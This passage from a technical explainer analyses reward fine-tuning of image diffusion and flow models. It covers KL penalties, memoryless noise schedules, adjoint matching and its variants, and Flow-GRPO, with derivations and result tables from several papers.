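| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
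| Gradient through only the last part of sampling, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, the model produced the same sequence every time. The table is good evidence for a KL penalty, but not for training the starting noise. The version without a penalty also left the starting noise untrained, and the reinforcement learning run used a different training algorithm. No row combines ELEGANT's algorithm and penalty with untrained starting noise. Uehara and colleagues also fine-tuned an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the aesthetic score. ELEGANT learned faster than penalised reinforcement learning and stayed closer to the base model than the version without a penalty, but again they didn't test the trained noise separately.

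ELEGANT needs two extra networks, and errors in either one shift the final distribution away from the target. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that it only replaces one hard problem with another, tilting the distribution of starting noise. Uehara and colleagues, who proposed ELEGANT, also say that it doesn't suit purely deterministic models, and most people run flow models deterministically.

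### A sampler that forgets where it started

The bias disappears if Z(x₀) is the same for every starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues guarantee this by making the base sampler memoryless, meaning that the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise. V is then constant, and the optimal distribution of finished images is the tilted distribution, b(x₁) · exp(r(x₁)) divided by a constant.

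In the two-noise example, a memoryless sampler makes good images half the time from either A or B. Z is then 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 1 = 2.5 for both, so under the path penalty, (0.5 · 4)/2.5 = 80% of the images from each are good.

For a flow model on the straight path used here, the memoryless schedule is

σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t )

It is infinite at t = 0, then falls to 4.2 at t = 0.1, 1.4 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 0.9 and zero at the end. With this σ, the sampler's equation simplifies to

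dx = ( 2v − x/t ) dt + σ(t) dB

The memoryless sampler is the exact reverse of a process that repeatedly scales down the values of a finished image and adds fresh noise until nothing of the image remains. The noise left at the end of that process is independent of the image, so the sampler's starting noise is also independent of the image it generates. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives the reversed noising process from the flow model's equation.

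DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), an early and much noisier way of sampling from diffusion models, also reverses a noising process. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that with a diffusion model's proportions of image and noise, the memoryless schedule matches DDPM sampling as the step size goes to zero. In theory, then, a path penalty on a diffusion model sampled with DDPM already avoids the bias. But many users sample from diffusion models without added noise, and flow models are normally sampled deterministically, so in both cases the sampler has to change during fine-tuning.

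### How much noise is enough

A one-pixel model shows why the noise has to be so large at the start. Suppose the base model's pixel values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampler uses the same σ at every time. A formula in *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) then gives a correlation of exp(−πσ²/4) between the starting noise and the final value, so some correlation remains for any finite σ.

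Now let the reward be r = −(x − a)², which is highest at a target value a. The tilted distribution has its mean two thirds of the way from 0 to a. The optimum under the path penalty depends on the sampler:

| Noise during fine-tuning | Correlation between start and finish | How far the mean moves toward a |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1 | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 39% |
| σ = 1 | 0.46 | 61% |
| σ = 2 | 0.04 | 67% |
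| Memoryless schedule | 0 | 67% |

The pattern fits Dandapanthula and Boffi's result that schedules with memory move the mean too little and leave the variance too large. It also shows that a sampler whose output depends only weakly on its starting point can come very close to the tilted distribution. In this example, the bias matters mainly at low noise.

A large constant σ causes problems near the end of the run, however. The sampler removes old noise at a rate proportional to σ²/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1 unless σ² shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. There would also be little time to remove the noise added in the last few steps, so with a limited number of steps some of it would stay visible in the picture. The memoryless schedule adds most of its noise early, while the blend is still mostly noise, and almost none once the details have formed.

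*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that multiplying this schedule's σ² by any constant above 0 and up to 1 leaves the sampler memoryless, because σ² still grows like 1/t near the start. The paper uses a smaller σ² to reduce the noise left in the final samples, but reports that this slows training.

### What Theorem 1 adds

Most users want to fine-tune with a noisy sampler and then go back to a fast deterministic one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a model fine-tuned with the path penalty will produce the tilted distribution under an arbitrary noise schedule only if training used the memoryless schedule given above. After training with that schedule, users can switch to any sampler, including the deterministic one.

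Switching samplers is possible because a flow model's velocity also gives its noise estimate, n = x − t · v. In a correctly trained model, the two estimates are consistent with each other, so the user can change σ freely. Fine-tuning under most schedules breaks this consistency, because the new drift is right only for the σ used in training. Under the memoryless schedule, the optimal new velocity is exactly what a flow model would learn from a large set of images drawn from the tilted distribution, so the estimates stay consistent and the fine-tuned network works like any other flow model.

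A scaled-down version of the schedule therefore doesn't let the user switch to a different noise schedule after fine-tuning. The final sample is still independent of the starting noise, so the path penalty has the right optimum, but the user has to keep sampling with the scaled-down noise to get the tilted distribution.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a one-dimensional flow model. Fine-tuning with a constant σ produced distributions visibly different from the tilted one, while fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule reproduced it.

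The schedule also determines how heavily the penalty counts at each time. Steering by u changes the velocity by σ · u/2, so the path KL becomes a velocity anchor:

path KL = average of ∫ ( t/(1 − t) ) · |v_tuned − v_base|² dt

The factor t/(1 − t) is 0.11 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9, so the penalty for changing the base model's velocity is small early in sampling and large near the end. AIG and SQDF do roughly the opposite and stay closest to the base model in the early steps. That may protect the variety of layouts, but it doesn't target the tilted distribution.

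### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes a perfect base model, whose velocity is exactly the average direction at every blend. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' base model was not perfect, since its images fitted their prompts less well with a very noisy sampler than with a deterministic one, so it is unclear which sampler's images the tilted distribution should start from.

A low training loss doesn't rule out such errors. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) constructs velocities that have an arbitrarily small training loss but still produce bad samples. A small early error carries the blend into a region that the training data rarely covered, where the velocity can be badly wrong without affecting the loss. Real generators also have room to improve. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained SiT, an image generator, with a reward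 for samples that resemble its training data, its FID without guidance fell from 9.38 to 2.62.

The theorem also assumes infinitely small time steps, which matters in practice because the noise is infinite at t = 0. A sampler with 40 equal steps can't use σ(0), so suppose it starts at t = 0.025 instead. The first step then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, more than the whole blend should contain at that point. Shorter steps don't reduce this initial noise, because σ² grows as fast as the step shrinks, but they leave more steps to correct it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) argues that the memoryless schedule isn't necessarily the best choice in practice. The large early noise may make the model spend too much of its training on very noisy blends and weaken the signal from the reward. The paper says that using the schedule requires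 capping the noise near the start and taking smaller steps.

Training also has to find the exact optimum, since a plausible approximation can cause large errors. Dandapanthula and Boffi study guidance, which steers an unchanged model during sampling, under the memoryless schedule. The exact steering term needs the average of exp(r) over all the images that could still result from a blend. Many programs instead use the reward of a single guess, much as SQDF does in training. In the one-pixel example, their formulas for this shortcut put the mean 108% of the way to a instead of 67%, and the variance at 0.14 instead of 0.33. The shortcut therefore pushes samples too far toward high reward and removes too much variety, even with an accurate reward and the correct schedule.

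Even if every assumption holds, the quality of the result depends on how accurate the reward is. Uehara and colleagues offer a partial defence of the tilted distribution, which is that a reward model is most reliable on images like those it learned from, and the tilted distribution never includes an image that the base model couldn't make. But the base model also makes some images that the reward model overrates, and removing the bias does harm in those cases. If the "good" images in the two-noise example were ones that the reward model overrated, the corrected penalty would produce them 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the biased one.

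## Adjoint matching as an algorithm and its measured trade-off

A memoryless sampler gives the path penalty the right optimum, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues developed a training algorithm called adjoint matching to find it. For each blend along a sampling run, the algorithm uses the gradient of the reward to compute a target velocity. It then trains the network to match these targets by least squares, much as in pretraining.

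### How a nudge at time t changes the final cost

Take one finished run of the noisy sampler and keep a record of all its random draws. If the blend xₜ were slightly different, the same draws would lead to a slightly different image with a different reward. The steering from t onward would also cost a different amount. The adjoint state α(t) is the gradient of this remaining cost with respect to xₜ:

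α(t) = ∇ₓₜ ( ½ ∫ |u|² ds − r(x₁) ), with s running from t to 1

As in the previous section, u is the steering and r is the reward divided by β. α(t) has one entry per pixel (or per number in the latent). Each entry is how much the cost rises when that value increases slightly at time t.

The program computes α backward from the finished image. At t = 1 no steering remains, so α(1) = −∇r(x₁), the reward gradient with its sign flipped. For earlier times, write F for the drift of the fine-tuned sampler, 2v − x/t. A small nudge at time t reaches time t + h multiplied by 1 + h · ∂F/∂x, and it also changes the penalty for that step. The chain rule then gives

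α(t) = α(t+h) + h · (∂F/∂x)ᵀ α(t+h) + h · ∇(½|u|²)

Apart from the penalty term, this is the product of J factors that DRaFT uses.

### From the adjoint state to a regression

At the optimum, a small change δ in the steering at one step can't lower the total cost. The change adds h · u · δ to the penalty. It also moves the next blend by h · σ · δ, which changes the later cost by h · σ · α · δ. The two effects must cancel on average, so for every blend x and time t,

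u(x, t) = −σ(t) · ( average of α(t) over the paths that pass through x )

Least squares fits the average of its targets, so this condition suggests a loss. Sample some paths, compute α along each, treat the results as fixed numbers, and minimise the sum of

½ |u(xₜ, t) + σ(t) · α(t)|²

over the steps. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is (∂u/∂θ)ᵀ(u + σα). Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that this equals the gradient from differentiating the penalised objective through the whole sampler. So far, the regression is only a new way to write an old method.

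The improvement comes from splitting the drift F into the base model's drift and the steering, F = F_base + σu. In the backward formula, the terms that contain the derivative of u add up to

h · (∂u/∂x)ᵀ ( σα + u )

The bracket is the quantity that averages to zero at the optimum. Because ∂u/∂x depends only on x and t, the whole term also averages to zero there. It isn't zero on any single path, though, so near the optimum it only adds noise to the targets. Dropping it leaves the lean adjoint:

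ℓ(t) = ℓ(t+h) + h · (∂F_base/∂x)ᵀ ℓ(t+h), starting from ℓ(1) = −∇r(x₁)

Away from the optimum, the dropped term doesn't average to zero, so training on ℓ takes different steps from gradient descent on the objective. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal steering is still the only point where the average loss is stationary, and so the only point where training can settle. The proof assumes that the steering can be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that a network with limited capacity will reach the optimum.

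For the one-pixel base model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lean adjoint has a simple formula:

ℓ(t) = −r′(x₁) · t / ( (1 − t)² + t² )

The factor after r′ is 1.10 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.12 at t = 0.1. It is zero at the start because the memoryless sampler's final output doesn't depend on its starting noise.

The same example shows why adjoint matching needs new samples as it trains. With r = −(x − a)², the tilted distribution has its mean 67% of the way to a and a variance of 0.33. If the network exactly fitted targets computed from the unchanged base model's samples, the mean would be 86% of the way to a and the variance would be 0.25. The base model's samples lie too far from a, where the reward gradient is steep, so the first targets are too large. They shrink as the samples move closer to a.

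### The algorithm, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the adjoint matching paper starts with a copy of the base network and repeats four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the current model with memoryless noise, using x at t + h = xₜ + h · (2v_tuned − xₜ/t) + √h · σ(t) · z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise. Store the blends.
2. **Go backward.** Score each finished image and set ℓ(1) to minus λ times the gradient of its score. Compute ℓ at each earlier blend with the formula above, using the frozen base network.
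3. **Compare.** At each stored blend, compute | (2/σ) · (v_tuned − v_base) + σ · ℓ |² and add up the results.
4. **Update.** Change the weights to lower this sum, treating the blends and ℓ as constants.

A term in step 3 is zero when

v_tuned = v_base − ((1 − t)/t) · ℓ(t)

so the target is the base velocity plus a correction toward higher reward. Half of each term also expands into

(t/(1 − t)) · |v_tuned − v_base|² + 2 (v_tuned − v_base) · ℓ + constant

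The first part is the path KL in its velocity-anchor form, and the second favors changes that point against ℓ. The KL penalty is therefore part of the regression target, so the program never has to estimate it separately.

Backpropagation through the sampler links all 40 network runs in one chain, so full DRaFT needs gradient checkpointing. In adjoint matching, step 2 backpropagates through one run of the base network at a time, and the terms in step 3 don't depend on each other, so the program can process them in parallel. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' experiments, an update still took 156 seconds, compared with 152 for backpropagation through the sampler with the same penalty and about 35 for DRaFT-1.

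Another difference is that backpropagation sends the reward gradient through the network being trained, whose derivatives change with every update, while the lean adjoint uses only the frozen base network. The full adjoint states were much larger than the lean ones. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues think this is a big reason for adjoint matching's better results.

The Adjoint Matching code departs from the theory in several ways. It adds a small offset to the noise schedule, which keeps σ finite at t = 0. The offset also keeps σ from getting too small near t = 1, which made training substantially faster. The loss covers only 20 of the 40 steps, always including the last ten. It also excludes any term above a threshold, because σ · ℓ is very large early in sampling and would outweigh the late steps. Only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps fall below the threshold, so most contribute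 nothing. The early velocities, which set the layout, therefore get much less training than the theory assumes.

### The 2024 experiment

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained their own 512 by 512 pixel text-to-image flow model on licensed pictures and captions, then fine-tuned it on ImageReward. They ran each method three times, using a separate random set of 40,000 prompts for each run, and tested each run on 1,000 other prompts. Adjoint matching ran for 1,000 updates of 40 images each, and the other methods ran for roughly the same wall-clock time.

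The Diffusion-DPO baseline adds noise to both images of a preference pair and trains the network to denoise the better image more accurately than the base model does, and the worse one less accurately. The continuous and discrete adjoint methods use the same penalised objective as adjoint matching but keep the full adjoint. The discrete version uses ordinary backpropagation through the sampler, while the continuous version solves an equation for α.

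The table shows results with deterministic sampling and no guidance. HPSv2 is multiplied by 100.

| Method | ImageReward (trained) | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | DreamSim diversity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 17.9 | 28.3 | 56.5 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 27.4 | 39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 24.1 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 41 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 32.7 | 48 |
| Diffusion-DPO | −0.96 | 17.3 | 27.8 | 54.1 | 33 |
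| Continuous adjoint, λ = 12,500 | −0.25 | 21.3 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 42 |
| Discrete adjoint, λ = 12,500 | −0.55 | 19.7 | 29.3 | 53.4 | 42 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 23.3 | 31.4 | 43.1 | 43 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 2,500 | 0.67 | 24.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 43 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 0.78 | 24.5 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 43 |

At λ = 12,500, adjoint matching had the same HPSv2 score as DRaFT-1, within the margin of error, but kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while DRaFT-1 kept just under half. At λ = 1,000, adjoint matching scored about one point lower on HPSv2 and kept three quarters of the diversity.

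DRaFT-1 scored far higher on ImageReward, the reward that both methods trained on. Its extra half point came without a higher HPSv2 or CLIPScore, so much of that gain may be reward hacking.

Diffusion-DPO barely changed the model, but this was a poor test of the method, which was designed for curated pairs of good images. Here the current model generated the pairs and ImageReward judged them. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues conclude only that Diffusion-DPO isn't competitive in this setting when the base model isn't already good.

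The two plain adjoint methods kept more diversity than adjoint matching mainly because they had learned less. After 42 hours, the continuous version had an HPSv2 of 21.3 and a diversity of 48.4. Adjoint matching at λ = 1,000 had reached 21.9 and 48.1 after 11 hours, so the lean adjoint's main benefit in this comparison was speed.

The experiment also tested the choice of noise schedule. With a constant σ = 1 in training and sampling, adjoint matching at λ = 12,500 reached an ImageReward of only 0.01, against 0.88 with the memoryless schedule. Diversity was higher, at 41.3 against 34.5. This fits the theory, in which the starting noise holds the reward back, although a model that has learned less usually keeps more diversity anyway. (For deterministic sampling, the constant-noise row repeats the λ = 1,000 results digit for digit, presumably by mistake.)

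### A penalty against early stopping

DRaFT and ReFL had no penalty in this experiment, so only the length of training limited how far they moved from the base model. Comparing them at 40 hours, long after DRaFT-1 had begun to lose variety, makes adjoint matching look better than it would against a well-chosen checkpoint. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues recognise this and also plot DRaFT-1 at several checkpoints against adjoint matching at several values of λ. Adjoint matching has the better curves for HPSv2, CLIPScore and diversity.

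The paper's results for shorter runs allow a comparison at equal scores. In the table, the first three rows have matching HPSv2 scores with deterministic sampling, and the last two have matching ImageReward scores with memoryless sampling.

| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1, 1,000 updates | 0.63 | 21.9 | 38.5 | 10 |
| DRaFT-40, 500 updates | −0.10 | 21.9 | 46.4 | 14 |
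| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000, 250 updates | 0.05 | 21.9 | 48.1 | 11 |
| DRaFT-1, 1,000 updates | 0.91 | 23.6 | 35.2 | 10 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500, 1,000 updates | 0.88 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 43 |

At equal HPSv2, adjoint matching kept much more diversity than DRaFT-1, though the three DRaFT-1 runs varied a lot, with a standard error of 1.6 on HPSv2. At equal ImageReward, the two methods had the same diversity. DRaFT-1 took a quarter of the time, but adjoint matching had a higher held-out score. These results suggest that adjoint matching's gains in ImageReward carry over better to other measures of quality, but they don't support the claim that the penalty preserves more variety for a given amount of trained reward.

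DRaFT-40 is a stronger baseline than DRaFT-1. Without any penalty, it came within 2 points of adjoint matching's diversity at the same HPSv2, a gap about the size of the margin of error. Its CLIPScore was lower, at 29.1 against 30.6. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used DRaFT-1, which they considered the best baseline, for most of their additional comparisons.

The results of adjoint matching also depend on when training stops. At λ = 12,500, diversity fell from 44.6 after 250 updates to 37.2 after 1,000. At 1,000 updates, raising λ from 1,000 to 12,500 lowered diversity by 5.9 points, so quadrupling the training time had a larger effect than raising λ more than twelvefold. In another test, with memoryless sampling at λ = 12,500, raising the learning rate by 50% and changing one other optimizer setting lowered diversity from 34.5 to 26.7, while HPSv2 stayed at 25.0. A model that had reached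 the tilted distribution would not keep changing in these ways, so these runs stopped well before the endpoint the theorem describes.

The results with guidance, which most users turn on, are better evidence for adjoint matching than those without it. At w = 1, adjoint matching with λ = 1,000 had an HPSv2 of 24.8 and a diversity of 32.7. DRaFT-1 had an HPSv2 of 24.5 and a diversity of 25.1 after 2,000 updates, then 24.7 and 21.5 after 4,000. Neither DRaFT-1 checkpoint matched adjoint matching on either measure, and the longer run raised HPSv2 only slightly while reducing diversity further.

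The experiment lacks an adequately trained DRaFT model with a constraint keeping it close to the base model. The discrete adjoint is effectively DRaFT-40 with a penalty, but it was unstable at the usual learning rate, so it ran at half that rate and had learned little by the end. The experiment also didn't include scaling a DRaFT model back toward the base model or mixing the two during sampling.

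### A derivation from the stochastic maximum principle

In 2024, dropping terms to get the lean adjoint was a heuristic that the proof justified only afterwards. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (Domingo-Enrich and Han, 2026) derives the lean adjoint from the stochastic maximum principle, a standard result in control theory that gives a condition any optimal steering must satisfy. At each moment, the steering u must minimise the Hamiltonian, which here is ½|u|² + σu · p plus terms without u, where the vector p is the sensitivity of the optimal remaining cost. The minimum is at u = −σp, which is the form of the target in adjoint matching.

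For a system without noise, the principle gives a practical algorithm called the method of successive approximations. It simulates the system forward, computes p backward, minimises the Hamiltonian at every point, and repeats. With noise, the equation for p contains an unknown random term, because p may depend only on the noise so far. Finding that term requires second derivatives of the value function, which are impractical to compute for images. Adjoint matching avoids this problem by computing a separate adjoint for each finished path, when all its noise is known. The regression then averages over the possible futures.

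Domingo-Enrich and Han prove three main results:

- A general version of the matching loss has the same first-order behaviour as the original control objective, even if the steering affects the amount of noise.
- If the noise depends only on time, the general loss reduces to the lean one, and its stationary points are the optimal steering under standard uniqueness assumptions.
- Gradient descent on the average lean loss, in the limit of small steps, is a continuous version of successive approximations.

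The last result gives a reason, which the 2024 proof did not, to expect the path to the solution to be sensible as well as the solution itself. It doesn't change the algorithm for ordinary image generators, whose noise schedules depend only on time. The dropped terms matter when the amount of noise also depends on the current blend. Domingo-Enrich and Han tested two such systems, one with an artificial target distribution and one with compressed images of handwritten digits. Keeping the terms brought the final distributions measurably closer to their targets.

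### Efficient Adjoint Matching

Most of the time in adjoint matching goes into a long noisy sampling run and the backward pass through the base network. Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, remove the second and shorten the first. They measure steering relative to a much simpler process than the base model, with the linear drift D(t) · x. The derivative of this drift is just the number D(t), so the lean adjoint no longer requires any network:

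ℓ(t) = ℓ(1) · (2C − 1) t / ( 1 − 2t + 2Ct² )

The constant C can be any number above ½. On its own, the simple process would produce pixels that follow a bell curve with variance 2C − 1. At C = 1, the formula is the one from the one-pixel example, applied separately to each number in the latent.

The base model still has to enter somewhere, or the method would tilt a bell curve instead of the distribution of images. Shin and colleagues put it into the final cost, whose gradient becomes

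ℓ(1) = ∇log(bell curve) − ∇log b(x₁) − λ · ∇reward

where b is the base model's distribution. The optimal steering cancels the bell curve, restores b and tilts it by the reward. Shin and colleagues prove that the optimal sampling paths are exactly those of ordinary adjoint matching.

The linear drift also lets the program skip the noisy run. Instead, the program makes a finished image with a 10-step deterministic sampler, then mixes it with fresh noise to get a training blend at any t. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sampling time per update fell from 16.7 to 4.5 seconds, and the adjoint computation fell from 34.7 to 0.4 seconds. The adjoint computation's peak memory fell from 73.6 to 1.6 gigabytes. Training on PickScore took 16 GPU-hours instead of 64 and reached a score of 23.16, compared with 23.00 for ordinary adjoint matching and 20.34 for the base model.

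The two methods were also close on ImageReward, HPSv2.1, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score. None of these metrics measures diversity, so it is unclear from the published scores whether the faster method has the same reward-diversity curve.

The equivalence proof doesn't settle this either, because re-noising a finished image gives the right blends only at the optimum, and Shin and colleagues state that convergence is not guaranteed in general. They also approximate ∇log b with the base model's velocity at the intermediate blend, which introduces an error far from t = 1. C has no effect on the optimum in theory, but PickScore was 22.53 at C = 0.501, 23.16 at C = 0.51 and 21.97 at C = 1. The test may also have favoured the new method, since every model was tested with 10 sampling steps, the number the new method had trained with, while ordinary adjoint matching had trained with 40. In the 2024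 experiment, cutting a 40-step model to 10 deterministic steps lowered HPSv2 from 24.5 to 23.2.

### Adjoint matching without noise

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* removes the noise and uses the ordinary deterministic sampler, with a penalty that depends on the size of the change in velocity. Because this penalty is no longer a KL divergence, the method avoids the infinite penalty from the previous section, but it also no longer targets the tilted distribution. The paper acknowledges this and presents faster convergence as the benefit.

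The one-pixel model illustrates the guarantee's benefit. With a quadratic penalty and the reward −(x − a)², the best deterministic steering moves every sample the same fraction of the way to a. If the penalty is set so that the mean moves 67% of the way, as in the tilted distribution, the standard deviation also shrinks by 67%. This leaves a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.33 in the tilted distribution.

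The paper also computes the adjoint for only the last few sampling steps and replaces the squared change in velocity with a higher power. With a fourth power, the correction grows as the cube root of the adjoint's length, so an adjoint eight times as long gives a correction only twice as large. This spreads the correction more evenly over the steps.

The table shows results for FLUX.2-Klein-4B, a text-to-image model, after 500 updates on HPSv2 with 20 sampling steps. LPIPS here measures diversity among images for the same prompt. Coverage, like recall, measures how much of the base model's variety remains.

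| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | 1.07 | 0.505 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 1.56 | 0.401 | 0.080 | 25 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 1.47 | 0.431 | 0.047 | 24 |
| Last step, squared penalty | 0.413 | 1.47 | 0.448 | 0.376 | 32 |
| Last step, sixth power | 0.470 | 1.53 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 32 |
| Last three steps, squared penalty | 0.422 | 1.51 | 0.454 | 0.306 | 65 |
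| All 20 steps, squared penalty | 0.382 | 1.16 | 0.449 | 0.262 | 346 |

With the sixth power on the last step, the method beat DRaFT-1 on the trained reward, diversity and coverage, though by small margins. With the squared penalty, it kept much more of the base model's variety but gained less reward. Apart from scaling, the squared version is DRaFT-1 with a velocity anchor on the final step. This anchor is close to the penalty that Clark and colleagues had tried and found less useful than scaling the LoRA weights.

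The same paper also fine-tuned SiT-XL/2, which makes pictures from ImageNet class labels, after turning each label into a short prompt for the HPSv2 reward model. Deterministic adjoint matching on the last 10 of 50 steps, with a squared penalty, raised the score from 0.183 to 0.316. With memoryless noise and the same ten steps, the score reached 0.319. Using all 50 steps gave 0.290 without noise and 0.279 with it. Using only the last ten steps added 0.03 to 0.04, while removing the noise added 0.01 with all 50 steps and nothing with the last ten.

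### Using the training data as the reward

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues apply adjoint matching to a different problem in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. Their method, discriminator-guided RL, corrects a generator toward the pictures it was trained on. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell real training images from generated ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and learns perfectly, its log odds that an image x is real are log( d(x)/b(x) ), where d is the distribution of the training images. With this as the reward and β = 1, the tilted distribution is

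b(x) · exp( log( d(x)/b(x) ) ) = d(x)

The optimum is the training distribution, including its variety. β has a correct value here, whereas with a preference score the user has to choose how much change to accept for a given gain in reward. A real discriminator is imperfect, so a generator could still learn to exploit its mistakes.

This method produced the drop in FID mentioned in the previous section for SiT, a class-conditional generator. The purpose of that training was to move away from the base model, so low drift would have been a sign of failure.

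### One regression for most methods

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) writes most reward fine-tuning methods as a single regression. The algebra behind such a rewriting is short. Suppose the loss at a blend xₜ is

½ | v − ( v_ref + w(t) · G ) |²

where G is an estimate of the direction in which the reward rises, w(t) is a weight and v_ref is a fixed reference velocity. The gradient with respect to v is (v − v_ref) − w(t) · G. If v_ref is the base velocity, the first part is a velocity anchor. If v_ref is the current model's own velocity, held constant for the update, the first part is zero and only the push toward reward remains.

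DRaFT-1 takes G from the reward gradient at the last step and has no anchor. Adjoint matching uses G = −ℓ, with the base velocity as its reference. Ignoring clipping, DDPO multiplies the random noise added at a step by the image's advantage. With enough samples, all three estimates point toward higher reward, but they differ in how noisy they are and how much weight they give each time step.

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* supports its truncation with this work's finding that successful gradient-based methods put more weight on the late steps, where the blend contains more image than noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had also found that training the last quarter of the steps well was critical. But GenEval and text-rendering accuracy have no usable gradient, so methods that train on them directly have to estimate G from scores alone.

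## Flow-GRPO and the dispute over whether the KL penalty works

DDPO and DPOK can train on rewards that have no usable gradient, but they need a noisy sampler, and flow models are usually run without noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) adds noise to the sampler and fine-tunes a flow model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. It reports that a KL penalty with a suitable weight prevents reward hacking and barely lowers the reward. Two later teams got worse results with the same penalty. One found that it held back the reward, and the other found that images still had visible artefacts.

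### Groups of noisy runs

Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use to train language models to reason. It runs the flow model with the noisy sampler described earlier, which in theory keeps the distribution of xₜ at every t, and sets the noise to

σ(t) = a · √( (1 − t)/t )

On the text-rendering task, setting the constant a to 0.1 gave too little exploration and slow learning, while 0.7 worked well and 1.0 was no better. Even larger values degraded the images so badly that the reward fell to zero.

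Training uses 10 sampling steps, although the finished model uses 40. This made training more than four times as fast and didn't lower the final reward. The training images are rough, but clear enough to check, for example, whether they show four cups.

At a = 0.7, σ is about half the memoryless schedule at every time, so in theory the sampler is still memoryless. In practice, σ can't be infinite at t = 0. If the noise starts only at t = 0.1, the one-pixel model keeps a correlation of 0.58 between start and finish, and the penalised optimum moves the mean 57% of the way to the target instead of 67%. The bias from the starting noise is therefore probably minor for Flow-GRPO.

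For each prompt, the program makes a group of images and computes the advantage of each within the group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − group average ) / ( group standard deviation )

The numerator is LOOP's leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (K − 1)/K, where K is the group size. Flow-GRPO therefore avoids the lagging baseline that may have reduced DDPO's diversity. For each sampling step, training maximises DDPO's clipped objective, with its probability ratio ρ and clip range ε, minus β times the KL of the step. If every update uses fresh images, ρ is always 1 and ε has no effect, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, so only the penalty restrains the model.

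### The KL term as a velocity anchor

As in DPOK, the KL of one step is |m − m₀|²/(2s²), where m and m₀ are the two models' means for the next blend. With this sampler,

m = xₜ + h · ( v − σ² · (xₜ − t · v) / (2(1 − t)) )

Subtracting the base model's mean from this gives

m − m₀ = h · ( 1 + σ² · t / (2(1 − t)) ) · ( v_tuned − v_base )

The added noise has variance s² = σ² · h. Squaring the difference and dividing by 2s² gives

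KL of one step = (h/2) · ( 1/σ + σ · t / (2(1 − t)) )² · |v_tuned − v_base|²

With Flow-GRPO's σ and a = 0.7, this becomes

KL of one step = 1.58 · h · t/(1 − t) · |v_tuned − v_base|²

Apart from the constant, this is the velocity anchor that the memoryless schedule produces, light early in sampling and heavy near the end.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

For GenEval, Liu and colleagues generated prompts from the benchmark's own templates and removed any that matched the test set. The reward gives partial credit, which for counting is 1 − |number made − number asked for| / number asked for. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from tasks the base model did badly. Counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95 and position from 0.24 to 0.99.

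The model also improved on things it hadn't trained on. Its score on 20 unfamiliar kinds of object rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew groups of five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

The table compares runs with and without the KL penalty. The last four columns give scores on DrawBench prompts. DeQA is a model that rates technical image quality.

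| Reward in training | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
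| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | – |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | – |

On GenEval and text rendering, the models trained without the KL penalty scored much lower than the base model on every measure of quality and preference. The penalty prevented nearly all of this damage and lowered the trained reward by at most 0.01.

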